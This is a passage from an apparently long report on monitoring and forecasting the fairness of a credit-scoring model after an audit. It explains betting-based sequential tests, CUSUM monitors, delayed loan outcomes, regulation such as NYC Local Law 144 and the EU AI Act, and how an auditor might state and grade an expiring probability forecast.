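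The lender could also run each test at a stricter significance level, 5% divided by twelve. It would then need about 75% more data to detect the same gap with the same power, and it would have to fix the number of tests in advance. A lender that might keep testing for years could instead halve the level with each test. By the twelfth test, the level would be about one in 80,000, and only a large gap would set off the alarm.

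### Betting against the model

*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that stays valid however often the lender checks the results. In the test, an imaginary sceptic bets that the model treats the groups differently, and the lender tracks the sceptic's winnings.

1. The sceptic starts with a wealth of 1.
2. Before each pair of decisions, one from each group, the sceptic chooses a stake λ using only earlier results. A positive stake is a bet that group A will do better, and a negative one is a bet on group B.
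3. The decisions arrive. Counting an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0, the sceptic's wealth is multiplied by 1 + λ × (A's decision − B's decision).
4. The alarm goes off if wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the chance of a false alarm that the lender will accept. For 5%, that is 20.

Here is a short run with the stake fixed at 0.5:

| Pair | Group A | Group B | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
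| 1 | Approved | Refused | 1.5 | 1.50 |
| 2 | Approved | Approved | 1.0 | 1.50 |
| 3 | Approved | Refused | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 4 | Refused | Approved | 0.5 | 1.13 |
| 5 | Approved | Refused | 1.5 | 1.69 |

Seven more pairs like the first would take wealth past 20. The auditor carries all winnings into later bets, so the amount bet grows as long as the model keeps favouring the same group.

If the model approves both groups at the same rate, the multiplier averages exactly 1 whatever the stake, so across many imaginary runs the average wealth never rises above 1. Suppose one run in ten reached 20 and the sceptic stopped there. Those runs alone would bring the average to 2, which is impossible in a fair game. At most one run in twenty can ever reach 20, and looking more often cannot change that. (The general result is Ville's inequality.)

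The speed of the test depends heavily on the size of the stake. Suppose the lender knows who would repay, and the model approves 80% of group A's repayers but only 70% of group B's, as it did after the shift to contract work. With a stake of about 0.26, wealth reaches 20 after roughly 225 pairs on average. With a stake of 0.5, it hardly grows because the losses cancel the gains. Chugg and colleagues use a rule that adjusts the stake after every result. The rule takes time to find a good stake, so a real test needs somewhat more than 225 pairs.

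The lender also tolerates gaps of up to five points, so the sceptic subtracts 0.05 from the difference in each pair. The sceptic plays two games, one for each direction, and raises an alarm if either reaches 40. Detecting the same ten-point gap now takes about 1,090 pairs, nearly five times as many as before. The number needed grows roughly with 1/(gap − margin)², so a gap just above the five-point margin could go unnoticed for years.

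In experiments on credit, census and insurance data, Chugg and colleagues compared the betting test with repeated ordinary tests. Uncorrected tests were occasionally faster, but only with a very high false alarm rate. Tests that halved the significance level each time were usually slower than betting. They also ran a fair model for 400 steps and then swapped in an unfair one. All the methods took longer, but betting remained faster than the corrected tests.

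The test is suited to detecting a gap that persists. If the model treats group B badly for a month and then recovers, the sceptic's wealth may never reach 20. Low wealth also doesn't show that the model is fair, because the sceptic may have seen too few decisions.

An outside auditor who sees only a lender's decisions may need more records than the lender does, because a refusal doesn't show how close the applicant came to approval. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) compared auditors who see only yes-or-no decisions with auditors who also see the raw scores behind them. For one model tested on US census data, auditors needed 2,349 records on average with decisions alone and 708 with scores as well. In an easier case, the figures were 191 and 77.

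### Limiting the rate of false alarms

A *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, is an older method that keeps a running total of how far the disparity exceeds a limit. Any shortfall reduces the total, though never below zero, and the method raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. If the limit is five points and the monthly disparities are 7, 4, 8 and 9 points, the total is 2, 1, 4 and then 8, so a threshold of 6 triggers an alarm in the fourth month.

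Because the total can't go below zero, years of good results don't delay the alarm. But a CUSUM that runs long enough will raise a false alarm, so users judge it by the average time between false alarms and by how long it takes to detect a real change. *KAISEN* reports both for disparities in clinical risk models, though only as an initial probe.

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) ran a CUSUM monitor on 21 combinations of model and dataset, after applying a correction meant to bring each model's disparity below 0.1. Nine set off the alarm within two steps of deployment because the correction had never brought their disparity below that level. Five passed at first and set off the alarm seven or eight steps into a simulated deterioration. The other seven never set it off, including one whose disparity rose from 0.010 to nearly 0.13 but did not stay high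 long enough to trigger it. The simulation fixed the size of each deterioration, so these figures describe how the monitor performs, not how often real models get worse.

### An interval for the current disparity

After an alarm, the lender will want to know how large the gap is now. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) presents monitors that produce a new interval for the current disparity after every decision. In the paper's main example, the disparity is the difference between two groups' average credit scores, which changes as the bank makes loans. A plain average of past records would be out of date, because older records describe people before the loans affected them.

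The monitor reverses the known changes in scores before averaging them. For example, suppose each repayment in a group of ten borrowers adds one point to the borrower's score, and so 0.1 to the group's average. The monitor sees applicants with scores of 6, 4 and 5, and the first two repay at once. Without the earlier repayments, the expected scores would have been 0, 0.1 and 0.2 lower, so the monitor averages 6, 3.9 and 4.8 to get a starting level of 4.9. It then adds back 0.2 to estimate the current average at 5.1. It does the same for the other group, subtracts one estimate from the other, and puts an error margin around the difference that shrinks as observations accumulate.

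The monitor doesn't need the bank's lending rule or any information about who is likely to repay. But it does need the exact amount by which each event changes the group's average, and it needs data on every event immediately. A real lender can't supply either, because other companies' loans also change its applicants' scores and a default may take months.

Henzinger and colleagues tested the method on simulations built to satisfy these assumptions. The intervals tracked the real gap, and each update took about 3 microseconds. The monitor also detected the widening gap in credit scores under equal opportunity that earlier simulations had found. In a second test, an agency divided its attention among several places, and incidents became rarer wherever it looked. The monitor compared the agency's chances of discovering an incident in two of these places, taking 28 microseconds per update.

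Each of these intervals has, say, a 95% chance of containing the true value at a given moment, which is a weaker guarantee than a 95% chance of containing it at every moment. A lender that raises an alarm the first time the interval excludes an acceptable gap is again repeating an ordinary test. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, give formulas for both guarantees when the rate being measured never changes. After 1,000 decisions, the interval for a single moment extends 4.3 percentage points either side of the estimate, and the interval that holds at every moment extends 9.4. Narrowing the second interval to 4.3 points either side takes about 5,000 decisions.

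Hidden conditions make long-run fairness much harder to estimate. If a lender alternates between long generous phases and long cautious ones, several months of records may cover only one phase and lead to a confident but wrong estimate. The method in *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) handles this by requiring an upper limit on the system's *mixing time*, roughly how long it takes starting conditions to stop mattering. In the paper's simulated lending example, a cautious limit of about 170,000 steps meant the monitor would need around a trillion observations to measure the demographic parity gap to within 0.1. When the monitor could observe the system's full state, it needed no such limit and gave much tighter intervals. In practice, a lender will have to assume more about its system or accept a weaker guarantee.

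### A working tool

*FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) offers free software for this kind of monitoring. The user writes the fairness criterion in nearly its mathematical form and connects a data source. The program plots each group's rates as the data arrive and marks every point where the gap between them exceeds the limit.

They tried it on the Google Play Store's content moderation decisions for December 2025, using data from a public EU database. More than 90% of decisions about Italian and English content were automated throughout the month. For German content, the share often fell below 80% but approached 100% at weekends. A monitor that compared each day with the one before would have flagged a change every Saturday. A lender should therefore use a monitoring window that covers whole weeks, and whole years if its business is seasonal.

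FairMon's basic warning compares the measured gap with the limit without allowing for chance. When data are scarce, the user can pull the estimate towards an expected value. Suppose the lender expects to approve 80% of repayers and gives that figure the weight of 50 people. If it approves only 10 of the first 20, the estimate is (0.8 × 50 + 10)/(50 + 20), or 71%, instead of 50%. This prevents large swings in the first weeks, but it affects the smaller group more, so a real disadvantage in that group takes longer to appear.

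### Outcomes that arrive late or not at all

The betting example assumed that the lender knew who would repay. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives loan defaults as an example of data that may arrive too late to be useful for monitoring.

Suppose 400 people from group B apply each month and 40% of them, or 160, would repay. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point fall in the group's true positive rate, the lender needs about 1,090 qualified people per group, which takes almost seven months of applications. If each outcome takes a year to learn, the last of them arrives after about nineteen months. The lender could not reliably detect a fall that began on 1 January 2027 until late July 2028, long after the auditor's horizon had ended. By then it would have refused about eight extra creditworthy people from group B each month, or 150 in all.

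*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested how delayed outcomes affect an alarm for falling precision (PPV). When outcomes were available immediately, the alarm went off soon after precision began to fall. A one-week delay set the alarm back by several simulation steps of about 1.7 days each. With delays of months or years, which are realistic for mental-health outcomes, the alarm never went off before the simulation ended.

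However long the lender waits, it does not learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Cano and colleagues point out that the classical setting assumes these outcomes become known too. The lender can monitor predictive parity, which concerns only approved borrowers, but not the true positive rate, which also depends on whether refused applicants would have repaid.

Suppose the lender makes trial loans to a random 5% of the applicants the model refuses. In group B, it would make about 134 such loans a year, of which 115 would probably default. The results would put the group's true positive rate between about 74% and 87%, which is too imprecise for a five-point margin. Concentrating the trial loans on applicants the model narrowly refuses would reduce the losses. The betting test can correct for this uneven sampling by weighting the records, but only if every kind of applicant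 has some chance of selection. Very uneven sampling also slows the test down.

### Unknown and small groups

Data protection law may prevent a company from recording people's race or other characteristics. The company can instead estimate group membership, as Meta does from surnames and postal areas, but errors in these estimates usually make a disparity look smaller than it is.

In the downturn that shows in applicants' files, the lender approves 50% of group A and 35% of group B. Suppose 90% of the people it labels A belong to A, and 70% of those it labels B belong to B. If the labelling errors are unrelated to who gets a loan, the lender will measure approval rates of 48.5% for A and 39.5% for B. It will therefore calculate an impact ratio of 0.81, which passes, although the true ratio is 0.70.

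If the lender knows how often its race labels are right, perhaps from a voluntary survey, it can correct the measured gap. Dividing the measured nine points by 0.9 + 0.7 − 1 gives the true gap of 15 points, but here it also increases the sampling error by two-thirds. The correction fails if errors in the labels are related to the decisions, for example if the model most often rejects people in segregated neighbourhoods, whose race is easiest to guess.

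Even with perfect labels, a small group may have too few applicants to monitor reliably. A third group with 40 applicants a month, of whom 16 would repay, would take nearly six years to supply 1,090 qualified people. In any month, its measured true positive rate could easily be 20 points too high or too low. A twelve-month average would vary less, but six months after the true rate fell by ten points, the average would have fallen by only five.

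Monitoring more groups also delays every alarm. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% across ten comparisons, the sceptic's wealth in each must reach 200 instead of 20, which takes about 75% more data.

### Faster signals and their false alarms

The lender can see some changes well before anyone repays. The table applies four signals to the three changes from the worked example. In the audit, the impact ratio was 0.88 and 73% of group B's approved borrowers repaid.

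| Signal | Delay | Downturn that shows in files | Downturn that does not show | More self-employed repayers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants' features | None | Change | No change | Change |
| Impact ratio | None | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Share of group B's borrowers who repay | About a year | 57% | 45% | 70% |
| Group B's error rates, from trial loans | Over a year | No change | False positive rate rises to 32% | True positive rate falls to 70% |

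Selection rates are the best of the fast signals because the impact ratio is itself one of the lender's criteria. The sceptic can bet directly on the four-fifths limit by comparing B's decision with 0.8 times A's in each pair. In the visible downturn, with the best stake, wealth would reach 20 after about 940 pairs, or a little over two months of group B's applications. But this bet would miss the hidden downturn, and probably also the shift to self-employment, because that shift leaves the ratio exactly on the limit.

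Monitoring applicants' features gives many false alarms. A lender that ran an ordinary 5% significance test on each of 22 independent features would have a 68% chance of at least one false alarm each time it checked. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* tracked 22 simulated features by measuring how far each had moved from its original distribution. Alerts appeared even before anything had changed, and they were unrelated to the amount of real drift. The model's precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, but none of the monitors that worked without outcomes gave a reliable signal.

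Missed early payments are a useful compromise. Group B takes out about 176 loans a month, and in the hidden downturn more than half of its borrowers will eventually default. If many of them miss a payment in the first few months, the lender will know something is wrong long before the year ends. The lender can also estimate error rates without outcomes, as described earlier, but only by assuming which kind of shift has occurred.

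A sensible lender would match its response to the quality of the signal. A change in applicants' features might justify reading a sample of files, while a sustained fall in the impact ratio might justify suspending the model.

### What should follow an alarm

Before the monitor starts, the lender should name the person who will decide how to respond to an alarm. That person needs the authority to stop the model and, preferably, no bonus that depends on the number of loans. Otherwise an alarm is likely to start an argument about whether it is right. Betting makes it easy to set stages of response in advance. If the model is fair, the chance that wealth ever reaches 5 is at most one in five, so reaching 5 is enough to justify an investigation. At 20, the rule might require the lender to act unless the investigation has found an error in the data.

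Data errors are common enough to check first. Meta's sampling software returned too few users for weeks, and a renamed field in a loan application could have a similar effect. The next check is to run the frozen set of past applications through the system again. If the decisions have not changed, the cause is probably a change in the applicants or the staff.

The right replacement for the model depends on the cause of the problem. After a faulty update, the lender can go back to the previous version. After the shift to self-employment, the previous version would make the same mistakes, and accepting tax returns as proof of income would help more. The lender could also hand the decisions to staff, but they may be no fairer than the model. In Amsterdam, caseworkers' decisions already showed disparities before Smart Check, and caseworkers kept doing the work after the city ended the project.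 The lender should therefore audit its fallback before needing to use it.

A program can also correct the disparity automatically. Cano and colleagues describe *enforcers*, which track the running totals and override individual decisions to keep a measure within a target range. For the lender, this could mean approving the next refused applicant from group B whenever the impact ratio fell close to 0.8. The ratio would stay above the limit, but two people with identical files could get different answers depending on when they applied. Some of the extra loans would also go to people who cannot repay, and choosing applicants by group may be unlawful.

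By the time the alarm goes off, the model's decisions will already have harmed some people. After the shift to self-employment, the lender refuses 48 creditworthy people from group B each month, compared with 32 if the true positive rate had stayed at 80%. Because nobody can tell which 16 are the extra refusals, the lender would have to reconsider all 240 of the group's monthly refusals, or at least those of self-employed applicants, starting from when the problem probably began rather than when the alarm went off. It can do this only if it has kept the files. In the hidden downturn, the people harmed are borrowers who should not have received loans, and they need easier repayment terms instead of a second decision.

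After replacing the model, the lender starts a new test with a wealth of 1 and a new 5% chance of a false alarm. If it replaces the model every few months, false alarms will accumulate again.

### Does good monitoring make forecasting unnecessary?

Henzinger and colleagues come close to saying that the auditor should monitor a deployed model instead of predicting its fairness. They argue that long-run fairness depends on decisions and repayments that have not happened yet, so people can measure it only in retrospect. They also compare monitoring to control engineering, where a system that reacts to measurements works better with an imperfect model of the world than one that follows a fixed plan.

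Monitoring is a convincing alternative to prediction when measurements arrive quickly and later decisions can make up for earlier ones. Meta, for example, can correct who sees a housing ad while the ad is still running, so it has little need to predict who will be online next month.

Lending is different because of the delay in learning outcomes, which more data cannot remove. A lender a hundred times larger would receive applications from 1,090 creditworthy people in group B in about two days, but it would still wait a year for the outcomes. Its alarm would come seven months sooner than the smaller lender's, but it would do far more harm in the meantime, because a five-point fall would lead it to refuse loans to about 9,600 more creditworthy people during that year.

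Reconsidering an application later does not always repair the damage. Someone refused a mortgage may have lost the house to another buyer. Investigators may already have visited the home of a benefit applicant whom the model wrongly flagged. If such harm is likely, it should be prevented before deployment, when the only evidence about future applicants is a forecast.

Monitoring also depends on forecasts. Cano and colleagues prove that if a system may change in any way, no monitor can determine its long-run behaviour. A coin that has always landed tails could start landing only heads tomorrow. Using a monitor to predict future behaviour therefore requires an assumption about how the system can change, such as a known effect of each repayment or a limit on mixing time. The lender also has to predict which problems are likely before it can choose what to measure. If it expects a downturn that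 will not show up in applicants' files, it should start making trial loans and recording early missed payments now, because monitoring selection rates will never detect the downturn.

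## Deciding how long an audit finding can be relied on

A monitor warns the lender after something has gone wrong, but a director reading the audit needs to know in advance how long to rely on the finding. Lawmakers usually set a date for a new assessment or list the changes that require one. An auditor can instead use the lender's own history to estimate how quickly the finding is likely to become unreliable.

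### Twelve months in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 lets employers rely on a bias audit of a hiring tool for one year, whether they have the same vacancies every year or have just doubled their recruiting. This rule is reasonable only if disparities seldom change much within a year, but those in Amsterdam reversed in less than a year.

A fixed date has the advantage that an inspector can check it without arguing about whether anything has changed. But New York's checks have been poor. In December 2025 the State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, while the city's own department had found one. The department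 has agreed to adopt most of the recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

Few audits are public. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) searched for every public audit up to early November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits, from about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The audits also measure only disparate impact, and only by race and gender (*Null Compliance*, 2024). An employer can therefore have a valid audit even if no one has checked whether the tool makes more mistakes about one group than another.

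### Reassessment after a change in the EU

The EU's AI Act sets stricter duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that evaluate people's creditworthiness (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026). Article 43 of the Act, as published by the European Commission, requires a new assessment after any "substantial modification". Under Recital 128, this means either a change that may affect compliance, such as a new software architecture, or a change of intended purpose.

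A downturn doesn't change the software or its purpose, so it probably would not trigger a new assessment, even if it cut the lender's impact ratio to 0.70. The Act leaves the provider, the company responsible for the system, to deal with such changes. Under Article 9, the provider must review the system's risks throughout its life and test it against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen beforehand. Under Article 72, it must keep collecting performance data and use it to check whether the system still complies. The EU approach is therefore reasonable only if companies look for problems in their own systems and act on what they find.

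Article 15 requires a system's accuracy and robustness to stay consistent throughout its life. Finck (2025), a legal scholar, reads robustness as resilience against disruptions to performance. But steady accuracy is a weak guarantee of fairness, as the earlier advertising example showed. Article 15 addresses fairness more directly by requiring developers of systems that keep learning while in use to limit the risk that biased outputs shape later inputs. That rule would not cover version 1, which does not learn while in use, even though its loans can change who applies next year.

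Under Article 44 of the Act, a certificate from an outside assessment body lasts at most four years for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III and at most five years for AI in regulated products, and the body can withdraw it sooner. But Article 43 lets providers of most Annex III systems, including credit models, assess themselves, so they have no certificate that could expire. A European lender could therefore rely on its first assessment indefinitely, as long as it kept monitoring the model and did not substantially modify it.

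These duties do not bind lenders yet. An amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for products. It also exempts systems already in use when the rules start to apply until their design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not the design changes. A private lender that adopted version 1 in January 2027 could use it for years without being subject to the rules, while its applicants changed completely.

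The same regulation lets companies process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias when no other data will do. They must delete the data when they have corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first. A lender that wants to rerun a frozen set of applications with each person's group attached would have to plan for this deletion.

The technical detail is still in draft. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a project page from the German standards body, lists a draft bias standard, prEN 18283, dated November 2026. The draft covers bias in data and in models, including bias that the provider and the user do not want "according to their specification", so a company's description of its system will partly determine what counts as unwanted bias. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC (2025) have allowed AI standards to skip the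 final vote after a positive public consultation, and to hold comments over for the next version. If the bias standard takes that route, its first edition could be published before known objections are addressed, and an auditor who measured against it should expect the requirements to change.

### Changes approved in advance

Article 43 makes an exception for systems that keep learning. If the provider specified a change at the first assessment and documented it, the change does not count as a substantial modification.

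The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices, under a power Congress gave it in 2022. A manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* along with a device, describing the intended changes, how it will test each one, and what risks they bring. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The plans can cover both manual updates by engineers and automatic learning.

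The lender and its vendor could agree on something similar. For example, the vendor could retrain the model each spring on the same variables and release it only if group B's selection rate changed by no more than one percentage point on the same applicants. This works if today's tests will catch the faults of next year's version. It doesn't protect against a change in the applicants, because it covers only what the vendor does.

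### Fewer federal checks

In Executive Order 14281, signed on 23 April 2025, President Trump told US agencies to stop enforcing civil rights law on the basis of *disparate impact*, the harm that a neutral-looking rule does to one group. The order did not change the statutes or court precedents, so private plaintiffs can still sue where the statutes allow it.

Because of the order, a forecaster can no longer count on a federal agency to notice a falling impact ratio and make the lender act. The law can also change during the forecast period: the guidelines behind the four-fifths rule were due to lapse in January 2027, its first month. An auditor would do better to predict that the ratio will be at least 0.8 than that the model will be lawful, because the ratio can be calculated from lending data even if the law changes.

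In *California creates independent AI auditors*, Belsky (October 2026) reported a state effort to create independent oversight of AI in workplaces through two bills, SB 813 and AB 1405. An auditor's independence makes a measurement more believable when it is taken, but it doesn't slow the changes that come afterwards. A state that licensed excellent auditors would therefore still have to decide how often they should repeat their audits.

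### How quickly the lender's finding goes stale

By the break-even calculation, the lender fails the four-fifths test if group B's base rate drops by more than about 6.7 percentage points, from 40% to below a third, while group A's stays the same.

Suppose yearly changes in the base rate are roughly normal and centred on zero. If their standard deviation is 3 points, a fall of 6.7 points is 2.2 standard deviations, and the chance that the base rate ends the year below a third is about 1%. If the standard deviation is 6 points, the same fall is 1.1 standard deviations and the chance is about 13%.

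The auditor can estimate the standard deviation by replaying version 1 on applications from 2018 to 2025, which gives seven yearly changes. If the estimate is 4 points, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation runs from about 2.6 to 8.1 points, and the chance of failure could be anywhere from under 1% to about 21%.

An auditor also can't learn much about a recession from seven ordinary years. Suppose that in nine years out of ten, the change in the base rate has a standard deviation of 3 points, and that in the tenth, a downturn cuts the base rate by 10 points on average, with a standard deviation of 4. The chance of failure is then about 9%, nearly all of it from the downturn. An economist's estimate of the chance of a recession would improve this forecast more than another year of lending records without one.

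Group A's base rate will change too. If it also has a standard deviation of 6 points and moves independently of group B's, the chance of failure rises from 13% to 19%. If the two rates usually move together, with a correlation of 0.8, the chance falls to 3%, because a recession that hurts both groups alike has little effect on the ratio.

The starting figure is uncertain too. The lender's headroom is group B's selection rate minus 0.8 times group A's, or 0.44 − 0.40, which is four points. If the auditor sampled 1,000 applicants per group, the standard error of the headroom is

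√(0.44 × 0.56/1,000 + 0.8² × 0.50 × 0.50/1,000) = 0.020, or 2.0 points.

A change of 6 points in the base rate moves the selection rate by 3.6 points. Errors from independent causes combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total is √(3.6² + 2.0²), or 4.1 points. This raises the chance of failure from 13% to 17%. For the steadier lender it rises from 1% to 7%, so most of that lender's risk comes from error in the audit rather than from future changes.

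The auditor can also use these figures to set an expiry date for the finding. If monthly changes are independent, the likely size of the total change grows with the square root of time. Suppose the lender will rely on the finding only while the chance that the true ratio is below 0.8 stays under 5%.

| Audit | Base rate usually moves 3 points a year | Base rate usually moves 6 points a year |
|---|---|---|
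| Exact starting figure | 22 months | 5.5 months |
| 5,000 applicants per group | 19 months | 5 months |
| 1,000 applicants per group | 7 months | Under 2 months |

New York's rule would allow an audit finding to be relied on for twelve months in all six cases. A larger audit of the steady lender would be reliable for much longer than a smaller one, but even a perfect audit of the volatile lender would not stay reliable for half a year.

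A finding's age is measured from when people applied, which may be long before the auditor signs the report. If the records came from mid-2026, they would be eighteen months old by the end of 2027, and the 13% would become 18%.

### Updates and late alarms

A planned update can reduce the headroom and still pass every test. Version 2 in the earlier comparison passed with an impact ratio of 0.82, but it cut the headroom from four points to one. If the volatile lender switched to version 2 in April, there would be about a 39% chance that the ratio was below 0.8 by December. So the auditor should replace the old forecast even after a successful update, using the new starting figure.

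The monitor's bet on the four-fifths limit detects a fall to 0.70 in a little over two months, but detecting a fall to 0.78 would take about 25 times as many applications, or roughly five years. If the alarm has not gone off by 31 December, the lender can rule out a long, severe failure, but not a mild one or a severe one that began in November.

Equalized odds is even harder to forecast. Suppose the auditor samples 500 repayers in group A and 400 in group B, and considers all gaps equally plausible beforehand. A measured gap of zero then leaves about a 6% chance that the true gap in true positive rates is already above five points. For false positive rates, the chance is about 4%. Together, these risks use up the auditor's whole 10% allowance for error before 2027 begins. The lender also will not know how December's borrowers fared until late 2028. The auditor should leave out the numerical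 forecast of error rates until the lender has run a larger audit and started making trial loans.

### The statement the auditor can sign

The original prediction was about the average impact ratio over all of 2027, which is easier to satisfy than a prediction about the end of the year. If the base rate drifts gradually, the volatile lender has only about a 3% chance of a yearly average below a third, but about a 13% chance of ending the year below that level. Anyone relying on the audit in December needs to know the ratio at that time, so the auditor forecasts the last quarter.

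Random variation among the roughly 1,200 group B applicants in that quarter raises the chance of failure from 17% to about 18%. The auditor rounds this up to 20% to allow for causes the calculation leaves out, such as a change in the mix of occupations, and should state that this adjustment is a judgement.

> An audit of 1,000 applicants per group in December 2026 found an impact ratio of 0.88. If the lender uses version 1 with today's threshold throughout 2027, there is an 80% probability that the ratio will be at least 0.8 among all applications it decides from October to December 2027. This statement does not forecast error rates. It expires on 31 December 2027, or earlier if the lender changes the model, the threshold or the way loan officers use the score, or if it enters a new market, launches a product or advertises to a new kind of applicant. It also expires early if the frozen set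 of past applications produces different decisions, the impact ratio for a calendar quarter is below 0.82, or the betting test raises an alarm.

When the statement ends early, the lender can keep lending, but it can no longer cite the statement and needs a new measurement. If the model's true ratio stayed at 0.88, the quarterly figure would still fall below 0.82 by chance in about 3% of quarters, which is an acceptable rate of false alarms for an early warning. The lender should also book the next audit for the autumn, so that the result arrives before the old statement lapses.

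The 80% applies only if version 1 stays in use. If the vendor has replaced the model in three of the past five years, the statement has perhaps a 40% chance of still applying in December, before counting the other events on the list. A forecast that covered whatever software the lender runs in December would need a lower probability than 80%.

### Testing the forecaster

Assessing the 80% figure, like assessing the original 90%, takes many forecasts. The auditor has to deposit each one with a third party before the period it covers begins, because otherwise the forecasts that turned out badly may never be disclosed.

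The *Brier score* is a standard way to grade probabilities. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the prediction came true and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if it comes true and 0.64 if it fails. If such forecasts come true 80% of the time, the average is 0.16. An auditor who wrote 95% in the same cases to please clients would average about 0.18. Both exaggeration and excessive caution worsen the expected score.

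The auditor can also publish intervals. For the volatile lender, a 90% interval for the last quarter's ratio runs from about 0.73 to 1.03, where a ratio above 1 means group B has the higher selection rate. Over many forecasts, nine in ten such intervals should contain the ratio later observed. An auditor could meet that standard with intervals too wide to be useful, so a grader should also compare their widths.

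Another test is whether the auditor's forecasts are more accurate than a forecast of no change. If the ratio goes from 0.88 to 0.84, 0.85 and 0.79 over three years, an auditor who predicted 0.86, 0.83 and 0.82 was closer each year than someone who predicted it would stay at 0.88.

| Year | Result | Auditor's error | Error from predicting no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
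| 3 | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

The auditor's squared errors total about a third of the other forecaster's. A forecast of "no change" can be hard to beat, and it is the best single guess if the ratio moves at random. In that case, an expert can show skill only by estimating how far the ratio might move. In Cook County, however, house prices showed the direction of the drift.

If a falling ratio ends a conditional statement early and the grader then discards the statement, most of the failures will disappear from the record and the auditor will look more accurate than they are. To keep scoring the statement, the lender can continue to run a frozen copy of version 1 on new applications after switching to version 2, and calculate what the last quarter's ratio would have been. This works for selection rates, but the lender still can't tell how loan officers would have treated the old scores.

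The greatest difficulty is having too few forecasts to grade. Suppose an auditor's 90% intervals contain the later value only 75% of the time, which is a serious fault. A grader who checks 20 independent forecasts, and objects when 15 or fewer of the intervals contain the later value, would catch this auditor about 59% of the time. One lender with one forecast a year would take 20 years to supply that many. Twenty lenders could supply them in a year, but the same recession would affect them all. If the correlation between their results were 0.3, the 20 forecasts would carry about as much information as three independent ones.

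Auditors can practise on old data, such as by forecasting 2019 from records that end in 2018. This produces test cases quickly and would expose a badly wrong method. It is easier than a real forecast, though, because anyone designing the method today knows what happened after 2018. It is also unclear which past cases are comparable. A good record with credit models is weak evidence about forecasts for a language model that screens CVs and that its supplier may replace in two months.

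### Can anyone make such a claim?

Some people would object to the 80% however carefully the auditor arrived at it. They would argue that a test supports claims only about the conditions it was run under, and that next year's conditions will be new, since nobody can sample applicants who have not yet applied. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) describes audits after deployment as evaluations of what a system has done, and adds that some effects become visible only over a long period, which makes auditing harder. The essay does not rule out forecasts, but it describes the limit that sceptics have in mind. Sceptics can also cite Cano and colleagues' proof about the limits of monitoring.

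On the opposing view, the auditor claims only that the ratio will probably hold if certain things stay the same, and the lender checks whether they do. If the vendor replaces the model in April, the claim doesn't cover May. Cano and colleagues' result is compatible with this view because it concerns systems with no limits placed on them, and the auditor's conditions are an attempt to set such limits.

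Sceptics can reply that the limits cover only the dangers on the list. People write such lists from the failures they already know about, and the next failure may come from something nobody thought to watch. The 80% has the same weakness. It depends on a normal distribution and a standard deviation from seven yearly changes, and the two extra points for omitted causes are a guess. People may also quote the number without its conditions. A press release might say "80% likely to stay fair" and leave out the paragraph about when that statement stops applying.

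Defenders of forecasting have a good answer to part of this objection. A lender that uses the model tomorrow is already assuming that yesterday's audit still applies, even if nobody writes that assumption down. New York's twelve-month limit is also a forecast, but it states no probability and treats every employer's audit as equally reliable. The lender faces the same risk whether or not anyone estimates it. A sceptic who applied the objection consistently would have to oppose using the model at all, or accept it only where mistakes are easy to reverse. That position may be right for home visits by fraud investigators. But it would also rule out loan officers, since their past fairness is no better guide to their future decisions.

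The two sides disagree partly about how often failures come from something on the list, and the evidence so far is mixed. A frozen set of prompts, one of the listed safeguards, revealed the change in Facchini's supposedly fixed OpenAI model. The Amsterdam case supports the sceptics, because a careful list for Smart Check would have included a change in base rates, but that change alone does not seem to explain the reversal.

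Auditors could collect better evidence by recording whether a listed event came before each forecast failure. If 16 of 20 failures followed a listed event, users would usually have had some warning, and conditional statements would deserve considerable trust. If only four did, the lists would have missed most of the failures, and sceptics would have a strong case for trusting nothing beyond the latest measurement. This count can include failures from any system with a dated list, so it could start well before any single auditor has a long enough record to grade.
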